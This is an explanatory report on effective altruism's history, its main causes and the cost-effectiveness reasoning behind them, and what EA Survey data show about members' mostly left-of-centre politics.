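# Political Diversity within Effective Altruism: Global Health and Animal Welfare, AI Safety and Longtermism

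## Effective altruism and its main causes

Effective altruism is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most and then doing it, and the movement based on that idea. The movement grew between 2007 and 2011 out of two groups trying to work out how to give money away well, one of Oxford philosophers and one of young people in finance. Its members now divide their effort mainly between global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Some pay for mosquito nets, some press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and some try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

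People who start from the same question and reach such different answers might well differ in their politics too. The movement's politics became a public matter in September 2026. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), reported with Beatrice Nolan for *Fortune*, describes a run of attacks on effective altruism by Trump administration officials, who object mainly to its association with warnings about AI.

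Effective altruism has no official definition. The philosopher William MacAskill led the drafting of the closest thing to one for a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) restated it more strictly as two projects: working out how to do the most good with given resources, and using the answers to improve the world. As a first approximation, he takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

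MacAskill left out any duty to give a particular amount, or to give at all. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted no such duty in the definition. MacAskill's reason is that a project, unlike a moral rule, is open to people with almost any moral outlook. On paper that leaves room for almost any political outlook as well. Members don't even agree on whether they are under an obligation. When a 2017 survey put the question to 1,843 of them, 56.5% described effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity. (Anyone who wanted to could answer, so MacAskill treats the figures as suggestive only.)

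### Two separate beginnings

Most effective altruists trace their ideas to a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (Levov, *Getting Good*, 2026). Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that you should wade in, even if it muddies your clothes. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so if a small sacrifice would save a child dying of hunger or disease abroad, you ought to make it.

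Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, according to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A professor who went on living like a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime. In November 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge a substantial share of their income to effective charities. By its own account, the society had 64 members within a year, and their pledges came to $21 million. More than 11,000 people have now promised to give 10% of their income, according to *Find the best ways to help others*, a page on the movement's introductory website.

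GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, began two years earlier and had no connection to Oxford. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends who worked in finance wanted to know where to donate. They found that charities rarely published useful information about whether their work succeeded, and the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began doing the research full time.

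GiveWell later partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up in 2011. As Open Philanthropy's *About Us* explains, that partnership produced Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that became independent in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving.

The name "effective altruism" also dates from 2011. MacAskill and others had just started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and wanted an umbrella charity for it and Giving What We Can. Seventeen people voted on the charity's name, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. The founders didn't intend the name for public use, but it caught on.

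### The test for choosing a cause

Effective altruists usually compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains that, by these criteria, a problem is worth working on if it is large, few people and little money already go towards it, and extra work would make a real difference.

Parasitic worms are a standard example of a neglected problem. They have infected about a billion people, and the diseases they cause are far easier to treat than cancer, but they get little attention because they rarely affect rich people. Well-intentioned efforts tend to fail on tractability. Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders what prison was like, spread to more than 30 states and probably caused its participants to commit more crime.

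Multiplying the three factors gives a rough estimate of what one more person would achieve. The estimate is the benefit of solving the whole problem, times the share of the problem that doubling today's effort would solve, divided by the number of people already working on it. In an invented example, solving a problem is worth 1,000 units and doubling the effort would solve a tenth of it. One more person would then add about one unit if 100 people already work on the problem, or a tenth of a unit if 1,000 do.

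This arithmetic can produce very large gaps between causes. In 2016, *80,000 Hours* scored ten areas this way and rated risks from AI more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, according to *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. Such a ratio is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, and readers could take a quiz to vary the assumptions.

One of those guesses concerns how much evidence to require. 80,000 Hours accepts both methods that are proven to work and those with a small but realistic chance of a very large success, which it calls a hits-based approach. It argues that insisting on rigorous evidence would rule out all research and all advocacy. Bednets meet either standard, while AI safety qualifies only under the hits-based approach.

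### What each cause does in practice

Global health is the easiest of the three causes to describe because its results are the easiest to count. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them children under five in sub-Saharan Africa. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out nets that protect families from mosquitoes while they sleep. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the price at about $6 a net and the average cost of saving a life at $5,500, the price of some 900 nets. Vitamin A supplements cost about $2 per child per year, at an average of $3,500 per life saved. Costs vary widely around these averages. In a podcast episode on vitamin A, GiveWell gave a range of $1,000 to $8,500 per life.

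The best-known animal welfare work is the campaign against cages for laying hens. Advocacy groups press companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date, then publish whether each company has kept its pledge. In *Crunch time for cage-free*, Bollard and Buckland (2025) count McDonald's and Walmart among the companies that made such pledges over the past decade, at least for their biggest markets.

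Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, puts the total at more than 2,750 companies. The count comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 groups in 74 countries. By July 2025, companies had met 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. That figure excludes the many pledges due in 2025. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) lists pledges whose deadlines have passed, including some that companies kept and some that they didn't.

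AI safety covers research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. On the technical side, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as intended, might study what goes on inside a model or look for the conditions under which it breaks. Other people work on policy, which can be quite ordinary work. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) describes acquaintances in the field who deal with computer chips, cybersecurity and the enforcement of export controls, or keep logs of AI failures. Olvera's own project in 2023 was to track which countries had rules on AI. None of this work yields a figure for cost per life saved, because the harm it is meant to prevent mostly hasn't happened.

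Plenty of the movement's work falls outside these three. Olvera lists testing sewage to catch new diseases early, getting lead out of paint, and campaigns to build more housing in American cities.

### From global poverty towards AI

AI safety came into the movement from two neighbouring groups. One was the rationalist community, which grew around the blog Overcoming Bias from about 2006 and later around the site LessWrong. Its members wanted to reason more clearly, and many worried early on about AI that would not share human aims.

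The other was a small group of academics studying existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that the future could hold so many happy lives that even delaying it would be an astronomical loss. This thinking contributed to longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key priority in doing good or, in its strong form, the most important consideration.

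People concerned about advanced AI were involved in effective altruism from early on. At the first Effective Altruism Summit, in 2013, staff from GiveWell and Giving What We Can met staff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. Singer and the investor Peter Thiel both spoke there. The next year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which turned many effective altruists towards AI.

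The movement ran its first survey in 2014. According to the EA Forum account, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. Together, these last three causes already had wide support three years after the movement got its name.

The large organisations then shifted their priorities more than ordinary members did. GiveWell funded only global health and development until 2014. Open Philanthropy put growing sums into reducing existential risk from about that year, and 80,000 Hours had placed AI at the top of its list of problems by 2016. The EA Forum article describes only a slight shift among ordinary members over the following years. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on existential risk, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), on longtermism, brought the newer concerns to a general audience.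 The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor, went bankrupt in late 2022.

The clearest break came in 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. It would keep its old material on other causes online but do little or no new research on careers in them.

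Effective altruists continued to support work on global poverty. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 financial year, 49% more than the year before and the most in its history (GiveWell, 2026). AI safety gained prominence faster, and by October 2026 Olvera thought it was becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes and recruits.

### Two camps, loosely speaking

For convenience, this report groups effective altruists into two camps. People in the near-term camp prioritize global health or animal welfare, though someone who cares about animal welfare won't necessarily care about global health. People in the long-term camp prioritize AI safety or reducing other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics.

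The label "long-term" can be misleading, because people in that camp don't have to accept longtermism. Anyone who thinks, as 80,000 Hours does, that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 can work on AI safety purely for the sake of people alive today.

*What are the best ways to help others?*, another page on the movement's website, describes effective altruism as a decentralised network with no leader who speaks for all of it. The camps within it are even looser, with no membership rolls or agreed platforms, so "faction" would be too strong a word for either. Many people support several causes, which is why the 2014 percentages add up to well over 100. The founders' interests also span both camps. Ord, for example, went from discussing the price of curing blindness to writing a book on human extinction.

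It is also unclear who belongs to the movement. Many people now enter AI safety out of worry about AI, with no attachment to effective altruism, and Olvera reports that many would rather not have the "AI safety" label either. In the critical essay *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) regards arguments about membership as beside the point. Rao groups effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry into one "EA formation", based on whose thinking these ideas have shaped. This grouping is reasonable for studying influence but works badly for studying political opinions, because it includes people who have never joined the movement and have probably never filled in its surveys.

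"Politics" also has several meanings here. A person's political identity shows in how they vote and where they place themselves between left and right. A cause's political associations depend on which parties and interest groups support or oppose it, and these associations can change while the work itself stays the same. Outsiders also attribute a political leaning to the movement as a whole, though they may know little about its members or most of its causes.

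According to Forlini, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, together with a promise of American dominance in AI. The quarrel was over AI and had nothing to do with malaria or how effective altruists vote, but the slogan applied to all of them, including a conservative who gives a tenth of their salary to buy bednets.

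## How shared principles lead to different causes

Effective altruists generally accept some form of impartiality, the view that a being's distance, species or date of birth doesn't by itself reduce how much its welfare matters. An impartial person can still think that chickens feel less than humans do, or that nobody can predict what would help people in the year 2500. A conservative who buys bednets and a researcher who studies the dangers of AI can therefore agree about who counts morally and still fund different work.

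Singer's drowning child argument deals only with distance. The Life You Can Save presents the story as the inspiration for its mission in *The Drowning Child Thought Experiment*, and it recommends charities that work on poverty. Extending the argument to farm animals or AI requires further premises. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, had to model several of these when it launched a fund in May 2026 to divide donations among causes, including the moral weight of animals, how far to discount the future, attitudes to risk, and uncertainty about AI.

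### Animals and future people

Comparing a hen with a person requires some estimate of how much a hen can feel. In its *Welfare Range Estimates*, Rethink Priorities defines a welfare range as the difference between the best and worst states a being can experience. If a human's range is 1, the middle estimate for a chicken is 0.332.

That figure compares the intensity of experiences at a given moment and leaves out how long each creature lives, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 and a ten-year life would have one-sixteenth the capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80.

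Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so the researchers looked for traits that might go with it, such as the ability to stop doing something that no longer earns a reward and switch to something else. They searched the literature for more than 100 of these traits in 11 farmed species, fed the results into several models, and scaled the output by the probability that each species is sentient. For chickens, the 5th and 95th percentile estimates are 0.002 and 0.869, which differ by a factor of more than 400. The estimates also assume that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter whose they are.

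Most people are impartial about birth dates in some cases. They would agree, for example, that burying toxic waste is just as bad if it poisons a child in 200 years as if it poisons one today. Extinction is different because it would mostly prevent future people from existing. Someone who wants every future person to live well may not think it a loss if some possible people are never born. For that person, the main harm of extinction is the death of everyone now alive.

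### Long shots and hard evidence

Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has the same expected value as saving ten people for certain. A risk-neutral donor would value the two options equally, but many other people would choose to save the ten for certain.

Effective altruists are split on how much risk to accept. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that 66% of respondents in 2022 were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of a high impact. Only 37% endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even if that raised the odds of achieving nothing, and 41% disagreed. Many effective altruists evidently accept some long shots but don't want to choose interventions by expected value alone.

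Effective altruists also differ over what should count as evidence. GiveWell rates the evidence for malaria nets and preventive malaria medicine as exceptionally strong, because many high-quality studies have found that they work. It rates the evidence for vitamin A supplements slightly lower, because results vary between studies. People in AI safety can't test human extinction in a trial, so they have to rely more on argument, forecasts and experiments with existing systems.

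The contrast is one of degree, because GiveWell also has to extrapolate from the trials it relies on. In March 2024 it made two grants to the same malaria medicine programme, at an estimated $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. In a guide to its estimates, GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) describes such figures as often highly uncertain.

Critics of the global health approach object that it favours whatever is easy to measure. A donor who funds only what trials can confirm will rarely do anything for future generations, however much the donor believes they matter, and so may act much like someone who doesn't care about future people.

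The best reply is that measurement lets people discover their mistakes. GiveWell has begun to check whether past grants achieved what it expected, typically two or three years after making them. A funder of AI safety has no comparable way to learn whether it lowered the risk of extinction. When comparisons rest on guesswork, the option that ranks first is also often one whose value somebody overestimated. This is a good reason to discount speculative estimates, though it doesn't justify ignoring them.

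### What a billion dollars might buy

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety reduced the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, the spending would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. That average reflects a 1 in 10,000 chance that the money saves everyone and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

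If the reduction were a hundred times smaller, the same $1 billion would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. Both risk figures are unmeasured assumptions, chosen to keep the sums simple.

By comparison, GiveWell's top charities save a life for an estimated $3,500 to $5,500 on average. AI safety costs about a third or a quarter as much per life on the first assumption, and at least 20 times as much on the second. The two would be equally cost-effective if $1 billion spent on AI safety cut the risk by between 0.002 and 0.004 percentage points. No one can tell from existing evidence whether the reduction would be that size or ten times larger or smaller, so people rely on their general view of how dangerous AI is and how much safety work helps.

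The price of saving a life through global health is also likely to change. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year and expects the grants aimed mainly at preventing deaths to save 86,000 lives. It expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced further money from Coefficient Giving and acknowledged that more funding makes each additional dollar less cost-effective, because the best opportunities get funded first. The same is presumably true of AI safety. Malaria programmes mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so counting years of life instead of lives would somewhat favour bednets over AI safety.

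So far the example leaves out people not yet born. If dangerous AI arrived only in 2130, almost none of today's 8 billion people would be alive to suffer the consequences, and the case for acting now would have to rest on later generations. For people who expect dangerous AI soon, the first assumption favours AI safety over bednets even without longtermism.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to longtermism, justifies much more public spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

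### Adding future people

Counting future people can change the result enormously, but the size of the change depends on how long humanity would last if it avoided extinction now. If the chance of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity would survive, on average, only about four more centuries after this one. With 10 billion births per century, preventing extinction now would allow about 40 billion future people to be born. If humanity instead lasted another 8,000 years at the same birth rate, there would be 800 billion.

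The table gives the cost per life for $1 billion of AI safety spending. The calculation is based on the disputed assumption that the existence of a future person is equal in value to saving a living one.

| Who counts | Risk falls by 1 in 10,000 | Risk falls by 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | $1,250 | $125,000 |
| The same, plus 40 billion future people | About $210 | About $21,000 |
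| The same, plus 800 billion future people | About $12 | About $1,240 |

With a short future and the smaller reduction in risk, bednets are still the better option by a wide margin. Somewhat surprisingly, a more dangerous world can weaken the case for preventing extinction, because if the danger persists, each rescue gains less time.

This way of reasoning is most problematic when the possible future population is very large. If the future could hold a billion billion people, a $1 billion project that lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in a trillion would save a million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. Almost any project claimed to reduce extinction risk could then rank above almost any proven way of helping people. Shulman and Thornley object to a similar implication of one prominent longtermist argument, that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme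 sacrifices from the present generation. They think this implication rules the argument out as a guide for democratic governments.

Longtermists can reply by going back to the first row of the table. They don't need astronomical numbers if they think good safety work has a reasonable chance of protecting people alive now. I find no flaw in that logic, but the argument again depends entirely on how much the work reduces the risk, which nobody can measure.

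### Adding hens

For animal welfare, the uncertain figure is the moral weight of a hen. In *It Only Takes 50 Cents*, Mills and Sweeney (2025) estimate that The Humane League's campaigns spared about two hens from cages per dollar spent between 2015 and 2024. They multiplied the number of hens covered by company pledges by the share of those pledges fulfilled, gave their own organisation half the credit, and divided by the cost. They counted companies that reported no progress as zero.

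Comparing the welfare of hens and humans requires a common unit. Health economists use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is a year of healthy life lost. Rethink Priorities gives an illustration in which a caged hen is 50% as badly off as a hen can be, and a cage-free hen 25%. If a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, keeping a hen cage-free instead of caged for a year averts 0.025 DALYs.

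The next table applies that illustration to the group's actual estimates for chickens. It assumes that each hen gains one year outside a cage and that saving a child's life is worth 60 healthy years.

| Hen's welfare range (human = 1) | Healthy years gained per dollar | Cost of 60 healthy years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (5th percentile) | 0.001 | $60,000 |
| 0.332 (middle estimate) | 0.17 | About $360 |
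| 0.869 (95th percentile) | 0.43 | About $140 |

At the middle estimate of a hen's welfare range (its capacity for feeling relative to a human's), cage-free campaigns do roughly ten times as well as GiveWell's top charities, but at the lowest estimate they do less than a tenth as well. Bednets come out ahead only if a donor puts the hen's welfare range below about 2% to 3% of a human's.

Evaluators also disagree about the number of hens. The Humane League notes that Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, estimated 11 hens per dollar. In its own model, the League assumes that caged hens have almost no chance of leaving their cages without advocacy, whereas other evaluators assume that campaigns only speed up a change that would happen anyway. The League has chosen not to publish the underlying data, so its estimate is hard to check. In an older study, Rethink Priorities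 found that corporate campaigns affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar, but warned that an additional donation might not achieve the same.

A sceptic can fairly object that these precise estimates rest on guesses about what it is like to be a chicken. The method also ranks bees above salmon, which the researchers themselves find implausible. They reply that dropping the assumption that only experiences matter would cut the animal estimates by only about two-thirds. In the example, that would raise the middle cost to about $1,100, still well below GiveWell's figures. They also see no good argument for putting the chance that chickens are sentient below 30%.

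This answers people who would ignore hens because the estimates are uncertain, since a weight of zero is also an estimate. It is less persuasive to people who think human suffering matters more than equal suffering in a bird, because they have rejected impartiality between species. Rethink Priorities considers their view very hard to defend, but the table gives them little reason to abandon it.

### Do effective altruists reason this way?

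If these premises separate the causes, people who hold different premises should favour different causes. The 2024 EA Survey, which about 1,850 volunteers answered, broadly supports this. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that respondents tended to give AI risk a higher priority if they accepted longtermism, were risk neutral, were comfortable with low-probability bets, or thought that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds (conscious software or something like it). People with these views also tended to rate global health lower.

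Support for animal welfare was associated with a separate belief, that ants may have experiences such as pain. The survey asked whether this was more than 10% likely, and more than 50% likely, and respondents who agreed tended to rate animal welfare higher. Few effective altruists work on behalf of ants, so the question probably measures a general willingness to take unfamiliar minds seriously.

The 2022 survey found much the same pattern. Elsey and Moss report that the four beliefs linked to AI also went together, with correlations between .21 and .47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many people therefore held some of the beliefs without the others. Respondents were especially divided on longtermism, with 46% agreeing that effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good and 37% disagreeing. Only 27% accepted the claim about digital minds.

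Preventing engineered pandemics is also a standard long-term cause, but in both surveys support for it was only weakly related to any of these beliefs. Perhaps respondents didn't need unusual philosophical beliefs to worry about pandemics so soon after COVID-19. The same could become true of AI as more people come to see it as an immediate danger. In 2024, however, concern about AI was still linked to longtermism. Respondents who gave AI a higher priority wanted a much larger share of the movement's resources to go to a category labelled "longtermist", although that category also covered global catastrophic risks in general.

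Correlations can't show whether people adopted the beliefs or chose their cause first. Highly engaged members were more likely to hold the four beliefs and to favour AI safety, so some people may have picked up both from their friends and colleagues. Others may have chosen a cause and adopted the beliefs afterwards.

A smaller survey, from the winter of 2023–24, asked more directly what had drawn people to the movement. Most respondents said its ideas had mattered more to them than its causes, but 31.5% thought they probably wouldn't have joined if it hadn't been working on the causes that interested them.

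### Which premises have a political side

Impartiality about distance resembles cosmopolitanism, the view that a person's nationality doesn't affect their claim to our help. It is hard to reconcile with nationalism, which gives the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" at least some basis. But both camps accept this impartiality, so it can't explain a political difference between them.

Deference to experts is a more likely link between politics and choice of cause. In the 2024 survey, respondents who wanted the movement to defer to mainstream experts tended to rate AI risk lower. In the United States, Democrats now express more trust in scientists than Republicans do. The long-term camp might therefore include more people who are suspicious of established institutions, on the right or elsewhere. This link could reverse if more experts became alarmed about AI.

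Distrust of the state has less predictable effects. A libertarian may like that private donors can buy malaria nets and that campaigners can bargain with food companies, but dislike AI safety proposals that call for new regulation. The same libertarian may also fear what governments would do with very powerful AI. Global health work does not always bypass the state either. According to Reid, GiveWell is expanding its malaria funding through the Global Fund, which has long worked with national malaria programmes.

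Most of the other premises have no obvious political side. Environmentalists appeal to future generations to oppose burning coal, and fiscal conservatives do so to oppose public debt. No party has a position on whether a one-in-10,000 chance of saving everyone is better than saving a village for certain, or on whether ants feel pain. A socialist and a libertarian could easily make the same forecast about whether dangerous AI is likely by 2030.

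## What effective altruists say about their politics

The premises behind the three causes are compatible with most political outlooks, yet very few effective altruists are conservatives. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right or centre-right. Nearly all the evidence on the movement's politics comes from this one survey, which is voluntary and open to anyone in the movement.

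### How the survey finds people

*Effective Altruism Survey*, the EA Forum's index of results, lists eight waves between 2014 and 2024 and a smaller supplement from the winter of 2023–24. In early 2025, the team at Rethink Priorities planned a shorter survey for later that year and a full one for 2026. As of June 2026, the list of posts by Moss, who leads the survey work, included results from neither, so the 2024 wave is the latest with published results.

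Rethink Priorities invites anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism, or engages with it however loosely, to take the EA Survey. The 2024 questionnaire took about ten minutes, and one respondent won $1,000 to give to charity. The team relies on other people to publicize the survey. According to *EA Survey 2018 Series* (Whetstone, 2018), those who helped that year included 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators and Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had many rationalist readers. In *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, Moss and Sleegers (2022) asked people who shared the survey to use a separate link so that the team could see where respondents came from.

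Some waves also screened respondents. In 2019, respondents had to say that they broadly subscribed to the ideas of effective altruism, could loosely be described as effective altruists, and had answered sincerely. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 2,513 of 2,987 people remained after this screening and some data cleaning.

These surveys do not use a random sample of effective altruists. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* explains that pollsters can survey Americans reliably because they know where Americans live, but nobody has a list of effective altruists. The first survey team looked where it expected to find them and knew that it had missed some.

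Pollsters can often correct a lopsided sample by weighting it. If women answer half as often as men, a pollster can count each woman's answer twice. But the pollster has to know how many women are in the population, usually from a census. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that effective altruism has no such benchmark, so the team can't tell which groups are underrepresented or by how much.

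The survey can at least compare people who arrived by different routes. In 2020, 59% of those who came through a shared link were men, against 83% of those who came through an email to previous respondents. If politics varies by a similar amount between routes, the headline figure depends partly on how many respondents came through each one.

The survey also reaches committed members far better than casual ones. After the 2019 wave, the team estimated that it had reached about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists. As one check, it compared the 613 respondents who said they belonged to the EA Forum with the Forum's roughly 1,522 active accounts. The response rate among less engaged people is presumably lower, but nobody knows how much lower, or whether their politics differ.

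People's politics may affect whether they respond. One reader commented on *The 2017 Effective Altruism Survey*, a LessWrong post asking people to take the survey, that they had given up partway through because the questions seemed to assume a left-wing outlook. This is only one complaint, but according to a comment on *Demographics II*, a report on the 2017 results, 42.7% of respondents skipped the question on politics. The commenter wondered whether they were wary of tying effective altruism to a political position or couldn't find a label that fitted. Non-response was less of a worry in 2022, when about as many people answered the politics question as answered others at a similar point in the survey.

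### Seventy per cent left of centre

The survey has a single question on politics. Respondents can choose left, centre-left, centre, centre-right, right, libertarian or other, or decline to answer. To save space, the team rotates some questions between years, and it left this one out in 2020.

Published figures for the same year can differ considerably depending on whether they count people who gave no answer. Rethink Charity first put the left-leaning share for 2018 at about 62%, then revised it to 71% a year later by excluding non-answers. The 2022 figure was 63.6% of everyone who took part, or 76.6% of those who answered. The percentages below exclude non-answers wherever possible.

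On that basis, the left-leaning share was 69% in 2017, 71% in 2018, 72% in 2019, 77% in 2022 and 70% in 2024. (The 2017 figure adjusts the 64.8% in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, whose total included the 6% who declined to answer.) The 2024 figure therefore looks more like a return to normal after an unusually left-leaning sample in 2022 than the start of a decline.

The mix of views within the left-leaning group changed more. The share choosing "centre-left" has risen steadily since 2014, while the share choosing "left" fell by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2024. Libertarians were more common in the earliest surveys, but their share has been fairly stable for several years.

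YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* (2024) offers a comparison with the public. It polled 3,288 American adults in November and December 2024, as the EA Survey was opening. Like the EA Survey, it draws on volunteers, but YouGov can weight them by age, education and how they voted, which Rethink Priorities can't do. The next table combines YouGov's "far left" and "far right" answers with the rest of each side.

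| Position | EA Survey 2022 | EA Survey 2024 | US adults 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | 77% | 70% | 26% |
| Centre | About 8% | 12% | 24% |
| Right of centre | 3% | 4.5% | 34% |
| Libertarian | About 6% | 7% | Not an option |
| Other | About 7% | About 6% | Not an option |
| Not sure | Not an option | Not an option | 15% |

The categories don't match perfectly, because the 2024 EA Survey had a separate option for libertarians, while YouGov's American respondents had to pick a point on its scale or say "not sure". This can't explain much of the gap, since counting every libertarian in the EA Survey as right-wing would still bring the right to only about 12%.

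People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 might be a better match for effective altruists. Of these voters, 61% told YouGov they were left of centre and 10% right of centre, so even Harris voters lean left less heavily than the survey's respondents do. Most of the survey's respondents live outside the United States, but American effective altruists are no more balanced. In 2022, 77% of them leaned left and 2.1% leaned right.

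The survey's exact percentages deserve some suspicion, but it is very hard to explain the shortage of conservatives by their being less likely to respond. If right-leaning effective altruists were half as likely as everyone else to respond, their true share in 2024 would be about 9%. For their true share to match the 34% found among American adults, they would have to be about eleven times less likely to respond.

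### Did the left walk out?

The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, down from 3,567 in 2022. One reader of the results suspected that this drop explained the change in politics, and that many people on the left had quit over the movement's recent scandals while few had become more moderate.

The survey team checked which of the people who answered the politics question in 2022 also took part in 2024. It could do this because most respondents log in to a forum account or give an email address.

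| Answer in 2022 | People | Traced in 2024 | Share not traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,013 | 228 | 77% |
| Centre-left | 1,080 | 292 | 73% |
| Centre | 209 | 54 | 74% |
| Centre-right | 61 | 9 | 85% |
| Right | 18 | 3 | 83% |
| Libertarian | 152 | 43 | 72% |

Many respondents changed their answer when asked again. Of the 228 who had been on the left, 154 stayed there and 61 moved to the centre-left. Of the 292 on the centre-left, 246 stayed, 32 moved to the centre and only seven moved to the left. People in the centre were the most likely to give the same answer, with 46 of 54 doing so.

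Sixty-one people changed their answer from left to centre-left, and seven changed theirs the other way. Some people will always waver between neighbouring answers, especially on a question this vague, but wavering alone should have produced roughly equal numbers in each direction. Many of these people therefore did come to describe themselves as more moderate, though they weren't asked why.

The share of people who were not traced was nearly five percentage points higher on the left than on the centre-left, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce in groups this large. The team therefore slightly overstated the case when it said it saw no sign that the left had been especially likely to drop out.

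People on the left made up 37% of those who gave a political position in 2022, but 34% of those whom the team later traced. In the traced people's later answers, the left's share was about 24%, though the team didn't list the later answers of libertarians or "others", a few of whom may have joined the left. Switching therefore took about ten points off the left's share, while disappearances took off three or four. The reader's theory may explain part of the change, but it isn't the main explanation.

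Caution is warranted because an untraced person may have left the movement, or may just have skipped one survey or used a different email address. The traced people also make up only about a third of the 2024 sample, so much of the overall result depends on people the team couldn't follow, including newcomers.

The team failed to trace 67 of the 79 people who had been right of centre, about eight more than if they had gone missing at the average rate. That difference is weak evidence that conservatives are leaving, and the right's share of respondents rose over the same period.

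### What a single scale leaves out

Several effective altruists have complained that the survey can't distinguish between people with quite different politics. For example, someone who wants to nationalise the banks and someone who wants a carbon tax and more free trade could both tick "centre-left". The survey team agrees that more detail would be interesting, but it has little room in the survey and wants to keep the question unchanged so that it can compare answers across years.

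An effective altruist argued in an August 2025 essay that the survey's left-leaning results hide a fairly distinctive outlook. According to the essay, effective altruists are liberals in the philosophical sense, who care about civil liberties, the rule of law and free markets, and hold to these principles more consistently than most people. They like the policies that economists like, and would rather tax pollution than ban it, give poor people cash than goods, and lower rents by letting developers build more homes.

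According to the essay, effective altruists also tend to treat political disputes as disagreements about facts that better evidence could resolve, and they are uncomfortable with the idea that some groups want incompatible things. They would rather write a paper for a think tank than organise a march, and they prefer small, reversible reforms to sweeping ones.

All this is one insider's impression. It fits some of what members do, such as campaigning for more housing, but the essay includes no polling on markets, trade or civil liberties. The essay also claims that effective altruists avoid putting public pressure on anyone, but a commenter pointed out that they are enthusiastic about corporate campaigns for farm animals, which depend on pressure, though on companies rather than governments.

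A reader commenting on *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) took a similar argument further and called the skew an artefact. On this view, the survey is picking up educated urban professionals who call themselves "left" to show that they belong, but whose actual ideology is technocratic liberalism, which moderate parties on both sides have held at various times. Another reader asked why, if they are all moderates, so many choose "left" when "centre-left" is available. In 2022, 36.8% chose "left" and 39.8% chose "centre-left". The liberal description may suit the centre-left group, but nobody has shown that it suits those who chose "left".

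The meaning of "left" also varies by country. A Dutch reader, used to choosing between ten or more parties, found it absurd to call American Democrats left-wing. Whetstone had already called the question "somewhat limited" in 2018 because it ignored geography. A year later, Rethink Charity noted that left and right may not be the main political divide in some countries.

These differences matter less than they might. In each of the countries with the most effective altruists, about 35% or more of respondents chose "left" in 2022. French respondents were more likely to choose "left" than "centre-left". National usage may blur the line between those two answers, but it gives no reason to think that many conservatives chose either.

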